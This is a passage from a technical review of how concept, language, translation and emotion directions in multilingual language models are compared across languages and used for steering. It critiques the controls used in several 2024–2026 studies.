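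Measuring how reproducible an offset is within one language would help to interpret the perturbations in NLLB-200, which combine sampling error with stable differences between languages. The typical cosine between two languages' offsets for related words was about 0.67. If two estimates of a single language's offset had a cosine of only 0.70, nearly all of the difference between languages could come from the choice of sentence, whereas at 0.98 the difference would be a stable property of those words in those languages. NLLB-200's lower scores for languages with less training data are consistent with noisier estimates, but the measurement could also show that the offsets in those languages are stable and differ from those in other languages.

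The two sets of sentences should also differ in topic and wording, because a shared context, such as Mathewson's river, can raise agreement by itself.

For a gender direction averaged over many word pairs, one can instead split the pairs in half and compare the two averages, but even shuffled pairs can give high agreement. The word2vec inflection offsets had an average cosine of only 0.295, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of 25 of them would agree at about 0.91. Averages of 25 offsets from shuffled pairs, whose average cosine was 0.111, would agree at about 0.76. Split-half agreement therefore needs a control, as offset consistency does.

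## Concept directions compared and transferred across languages in large language models

Large language models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen are not directly trained to give translations similar vectors, so agreement between languages is less expected in them than in NLLB-200. Researchers can also add a direction to a model's internal state while it generates text and see whether the output changes, including in languages other than the one the direction came from.

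### Directions from internal states and output vectors

A language model processes text in layers. Every token has a vector, its internal state, that each layer adds to. Each emotion or sentiment direction in the previous section was the difference between the average internal states for two sets of texts.

A direction can also come from the model's output vectors. The model has one output vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of its final state λ with each output vector and turns the results into probabilities:

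P(y) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ · γ(y′)), with the sum over all tokens y′

For the ratio of two probabilities the denominator cancels, which leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

A change in the model's final hidden state makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" if it has a positive dot product with the offset from the output vector of "king" to that of "queen". If the offset from "man" to "woman" points in the same direction, the same change also makes "woman" more likely relative to "man".

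However, the angles between output vectors are partly arbitrary. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final state by the inverse of Aᵀ does not change the dot products in the formula or the model's predictions, but it can change the cosines between offsets.

In 2024 Park, Choe and Veitch proposed an inner product that avoids this problem. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied it to multilingual models. The formula is

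⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. It records how widely the vectors spread in each direction, and its inverse scales the wide directions down and the narrow ones up. If a matrix A transforms all the output vectors, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the A's cancel:

(Aγ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Aγ′) = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

The adjustment is also meant to put the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary without the other, as the sex a word refers to can vary without its language. The following example uses a vocabulary of four words with invented output vectors.

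| | English | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man | (−4, −1) | (0, 1) |
| woman | (0, −1) | (4, 1) |

The offset from "man" to "woman" is (4, 0) in both languages, and the offset from an English word to its Spanish translation is (4, 2) for both words. The ordinary cosine between the two offsets is 0.89, so gender and language look like nearly the same direction. The covariance matrix has the rows (8, 2) and (2, 1), and the inner product of the two offsets, weighted by the inverse of this matrix, is 0.

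The gender and language directions are exactly at right angles in this vocabulary because every combination of gender and language is equally common. In a real vocabulary, most tokens refer to neither men nor women and some languages have far more tokens than others, so concepts that seem independent will be only roughly at right angles.

### Languages as directions

Marinov and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with four Germanic and four Romance languages, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, such as English and French, they averaged the output-vector offsets between words and their translations. They averaged offsets for three other concepts, including male-to-female, in the same way. They could use only words that the model stores as a single token, which excluded words like "princess".

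To test whether each direction was stable, they left out one word pair at a time, computed the direction from the rest, and projected the left-out pair's offset onto it. Offsets between random words projected to about zero. Male-to-female pairs separated cleanly from this baseline, most language pairs separated partly, and closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish separated only weakly.

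Random words are an easy baseline to beat. Shuffled pairs would probably have scored nearly as high as true translations, as with countries and capitals in word2vec, and the same may hold for male and female words.

Under the adjusted inner product, language contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues note that this adjustment can make almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space look orthogonal, so they focus on the exceptions. These reflected both known relationships between languages and surface features of writing. For example, contrasts involving German overlapped with a capitalization direction, since German capitalizes its nouns.

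The languages of each family also formed what the paper calls a simplex, which for four languages is a tetrahedron. This is weak evidence on its own, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

Next, the team projected French and Spanish Wikipedia passages onto the directions. The two sets separated along directions involving French or Spanish but overlapped heavily along the male-to-female direction. The difference between French and Spanish in these models is therefore largely separate from gender, as one would expect if a language shift and a gender offset simply add.

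Finally, they added the directions to the model's state. As they increased the strength, the odds between the two words of a pair shifted steadily in the expected direction, but the effect on generated text was limited. One reason is that the odds only compare the two words with each other. Suppose "king" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "queen" 1 in 100,000. Raising the odds of "queen" against "king" tenfold makes the two equally likely, but the model will still almost always write something else.

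The study derives one male-to-female direction per model from a single set of word pairs and does not compare it with the same direction derived from another language. It also covers only languages from two Indo-European families, all written in the Latin alphabet, so it provides no evidence about Turkish or Yoruba.

### How a second language changes English

The English part of a multilingual model depends on what else the model was trained on, though comparisons between languages often treat English as a fixed reference point. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* with 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters and the same design, tokenizer and data source. Each bilingual model was trained on English and either Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

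To compare a bilingual model with an English-only one, they proceeded as follows.

1. Fit a rotation between the two models' spaces on 3,000 common English words.
2. Choose 50 contrasts, such as white/red and mother/father, and take the offset between the two words in each model, scaled to length 1.
3. Project 1,000 other English concepts, such as "wedding dress", onto these offsets in both models.
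4. Average the absolute differences between the two models' projections.
5. Subtract the average difference between English-only models that differ only in their random starting point.

The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this baseline in all four versions of the experiment. The median excess was 0.16 when both models had trained on the same amount of English, and 0.53 when they had trained for the same number of steps. When the models had no English training documents in common, the medians were 0.18 and 0.32. The excess was small at the input, largest on average in the middle layers, and smaller again in the last layers. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a new rotation at every layer, and the middle-layer peak remained after they scaled all vectors to the same length.

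Two English-only models with different starting points differed by 2.26 or 3.20 on this measure, depending on the length of training, and a second language added only about 7% to 17% to that difference. The difference grew with all eight second languages, but the same concept could move towards either end of a contrast depending on the language. Each bilingual condition had only one training run.

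The shifts also had little to do with culture. Mukherjee and colleagues included 100 plain physical words, such as body parts, as a control, and these shifted at least as much as the main concepts (0.48 against 0.39). Each model also has its own contrast offsets, so if "wedding dress" falls at a different point between white and red, the score doesn't show whether the concept has moved or the white-to-red offset has changed direction.

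Even so, some agreement between the English and Chinese offsets in a multilingual model could arise because learning Chinese has shifted its representations of English words. This effect was largest in the middle layers, where researchers often take their concept directions.

### Topic vectors in five languages

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) compared concept directions from different languages within the same model, then tested them. They studied Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Aya-23-35B and Gemma-2-27B in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Their dataset has 72 words, each with ten sentences that contain it and ten open-ended prompts in every language. GPT-4o wrote the texts, and native speakers corrected them.

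A topic vector is the model's average internal state over sentences containing the target word, minus its average over a contrasting set of sentences. For "good", the contrasting sentences contain "bad". For words without a natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", the contrasting sentences are a general set.

Topic vectors for the same word in different languages had a cosine of about 0.8. This is a stronger result than Mathewson's offset consistency of 0.84, since a cosine of 0.8 between two languages corresponds to a consistency of about 0.89. But GPT-4o wrote the sentences in all five languages, which may have made them more alike than independently written ones.

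The cosine rose further when Schut and colleagues added a language vector, the average difference between the states for two languages. If the effects of language and topic were additive, this would not help, because the language shift would already have cancelled in the topic vector. Some of the difference between the topic vectors therefore seems to depend on the combination of language and topic.

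They then gave the models prompts and steered the output with two vectors, a topic vector to push the text towards the target word and a language vector to keep it in the right language. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and did not break down into repetition. They chose the vectors' strengths using five words left out of the main test, and reported the best layers.

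Vectors from other languages worked, and English vectors generally worked best, even better than those from the language of the prompt and output. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose content words in a space close to English. They support this with the logit lens, which applies the output vectors to the states of earlier layers to find the words closest to them. When the models wrote Mandarin, an English equivalent of the word appeared in earlier layers for 71% of words in Gemma, whose only main training language is English, and for 41% in Aya, which was trained on 23 languages.

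At least part of the English advantage may arise because the English vectors are better estimates. If a direction has reliability g, as defined for split-half agreement, its cosine with the true direction is √g. A vector with a reliability of 0.9 therefore has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, and one with a reliability of 0.5 has a cosine of 0.71. If the English estimate were the most reliable, it would steer best even if all five languages had the same topic direction. English words were also split into fewer pieces on average, 1.39 in Llama against 2.03 for French and 2.12 for German. Measuring the reliability of the vectors in each language, or using more sentences for the weaker languages, would show how much of the advantage remains.

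The comparison between languages is the main control in this experiment. Schut and colleagues don't report how often a random vector of the same length produces the target word. That rate must be close to zero for a word like "thermodynamics", but it may not be for "water" or "dog", because the prompts were designed to make the target word a plausible next word.

In a related experiment, researchers took a model's internal states for facts such as "the capital of Canada" in two languages and mixed them in varying proportions. Mixing mainly changed the language of the answers, while their accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies of the two languages on their own. This fits an additive model in which a state is the sum of a component for the fact and a component for the language.

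### Translation vectors

A function vector represents a task instead of a topic. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues extracted function vectors for single-word translation from three models with two to three billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya). The method uses attention heads, which copy information from one token to another.

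1. Give the model prompts with several English words and their French translations, followed by a new English word. Record each head's average output.
2. Make corrupted prompts in which the French words are in the wrong order, so that the model can't tell what the task is.
3. In the corrupted prompts, replace one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
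4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

The team made three such vectors, from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs. They added each one to the model's state on prompts without examples, using 120 new English words, and measured the rank of the correct translation among all possible next tokens.

The correct word moved up in all ten target languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, and it moved furthest in those where it had started lowest. A single vector often raised translations into several languages at once. In Gemma, for the word "password", the probability of Spanish "contraseña" rose by 2.9 percentage points and that of Russian "пароль" by 0.7. The vector therefore seems to prompt translation without specifying the target language.

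All the translation directions also shared 8 of their 10 most influential attention heads in Gemma, 7 in Llama and 6 in Tiny Aya. Models of this size have hundreds of heads, so chance would produce almost no overlap.

However, a word's rank can improve a lot without changing what the model writes. As Laiyk and colleagues point out, the model will still never write a word that has moved from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000. They don't report a control with a random vector or with the function vector of another task. A purely generic effect is unlikely because the promoted words include translations, but some of the gain could come from the vector promoting single-word answers of any kind.

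They also ran the reverse test, removing the vector's direction from the model's state with the same subtraction the gender studies used. The correct translations fell in rank, again in languages other than the one the vector came from. The model's general performance suffered less, with benchmark accuracy changing by two points or less except for a three-point drop for Gemma on one set of yes-or-no questions.

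### Emotion vectors

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, give the fullest table of transfer between languages. The task was to label sentences in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian with emotions such as joy, fear and anger. They extracted a function vector from prompts with five labelled examples in one language, then added it to Qwen3-8B as the model labelled sentences in another language without examples. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B.

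The experiments used a normal prompt, which lists the possible emotions, and a misleading prompt, which adds irrelevant labels such as colours and nations. The table gives Qwen's F1 scores, which account for both missed and wrong labels on a scale from 0 to 100. The rows for other languages average the results of the four vectors taken from languages other than the target.

| Prompt and vector | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
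| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, no vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Normal, vector from the same language | 53.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 | 74.5 |
| Normal, vectors from other languages | 52.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 61.4 | 71.6 |
| Misleading, no vector | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Misleading, vector from the same language | 48.6 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 54.0 | 64.6 |
| Misleading, vectors from other languages | 47.8 | 37.9 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 59.0 |

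With the normal prompt, a vector from the target language raised the score by 22 points on average and a vector from another language raised it by 21, so transfer was nearly complete. For German and Chinese, vectors from other languages did slightly better than the language's own.

It is less clear what transferred. Without the vector, the misleading prompt led the model to answer "yellow" for a sentence about fear, so much of the gain probably comes from getting the model to choose the right kind of label. In the tests without examples, Xue and colleagues scored only the first token of the answer, so a vector that merely makes the model begin with an emotion word instead of an introductory phrase would raise the score in every language. A random vector and a function vector from a different labelling task would be useful further controls.

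The vector helped less when the prompt contained examples. It raised Qwen's scores in 21 of the 25 combinations of example language and test language, and lowered them slightly in the other four. Some gains were large, such as from 45.2 to 59.1 for German sentences with English examples.

The cosines between the emotion vectors of different languages were 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama. These are not comparable with the 0.8 for topic vectors, because the emotion vectors are function vectors, which are sums of average outputs with nothing subtracted. Features shared by the prompts, such as their layout, therefore stay in the vectors and raise the cosines, just as a common mean raises the cosines between word vectors. Comparing the emotion vector with the vector of an unrelated task that uses the same layout would show how much of the similarity is due to emotion.

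### Directions from synthetic stories

Scherbakov and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger set of concepts, the 1,036 contrasts they had estimated from stories. For each contrast, they computed the direction from four of the five languages and used it to separate the two kinds of story in the omitted language. The median AUC ranged from 0.997 to 0.999 across the three models.

A direction from four languages draws on more stories than a direction from one, so the test was repeated with 150 stories per side for both. The median difference in AUC was zero, meaning that a direction from the other four languages typically detected a concept in, say, Russian stories as well as a Russian direction did. However, the same language models wrote the stories in all five languages, and the near-perfect scores left little room for a difference to appear.

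They also steered the models by adding each direction, scaled to between 10% and 50% of the typical length of the model's state, at every position of the answer. Another language model then gave the text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. At the best settings, the harmonic mean of the three ratings was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B. Stronger steering made the concept more visible but lowered the relevance and fluency ratings.

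These scores come from directions computed from all five languages together. They show that a pooled direction changes what a model writes, but not how a direction computed from Chinese alone would affect German text.

### What transfer adds to a cosine

A cosine of 0.8 between an English direction and a German one means that the English direction has a part of length 0.8 along the German one and a part of length 0.6 at right angles to it. The cosine does not show what either part does. The shared part could reflect something incidental, such as the layout of the prompts, and the part at right angles could be harmless or could push the text off topic. A transfer experiment measures the effect directly. If only the shared part affects the output, the English direction should have about 80% of the German one's effect at the same strength.

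Transfer also does not require choosing an inner product, since the model's later layers determine the outcome. It can succeed even when most directions do not match, as it did for the gender classifiers in mBERT.

Steering tests what the model can respond to, and the added vector may put it into a state that ordinary text never produces. At the highest strength Scherbakov and colleagues used, 47% of Qwen's answers became repetitive when they steered towards the second concept of each pair, so that state was well outside the normal range. Schut and colleagues list the same risk as a limitation of their own steering. Successful steering shows that the later layers turn the added direction into the expected words, but when the model reads a German sentence about love, it might reach the German word for "love" by another route.

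Removing a direction tests more directly whether the model relies on it, since a loss of ability suggests that it does. Of these studies, only the translation study did this across languages, and its evidence is a fall in rank, not a count of failed translations. Removal can mislead because it can cause general damage, which is why Laiyk and colleagues checked the benchmarks, or appear to do nothing when the model has a second copy of the information.

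Schut and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the concepts a model encodes and those it uses when it generates text. They suggest this may explain why some earlier studies found a concept space common to all languages while their own steering results favoured English. A model could encode a concept in a form shared by all its languages but choose its next word using a different form that is closer to English.

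None of these experiments applied a gender offset from one language in another. One could add the offset between the Turkish words for "man" and "woman" to the model's state just before it writes the Korean word for "king", and measure how likely it then is to write the Korean word for "queen". For comparison, the Korean offset would show the effect of a perfect match, and a Turkish offset of the same length between two unrelated words would show the effect of an arbitrary direction. To test whether the model uses the offset, one could remove the Turkish direction while the model reads ordinary Korean text about kings and queens, and count how often it confuses the two.
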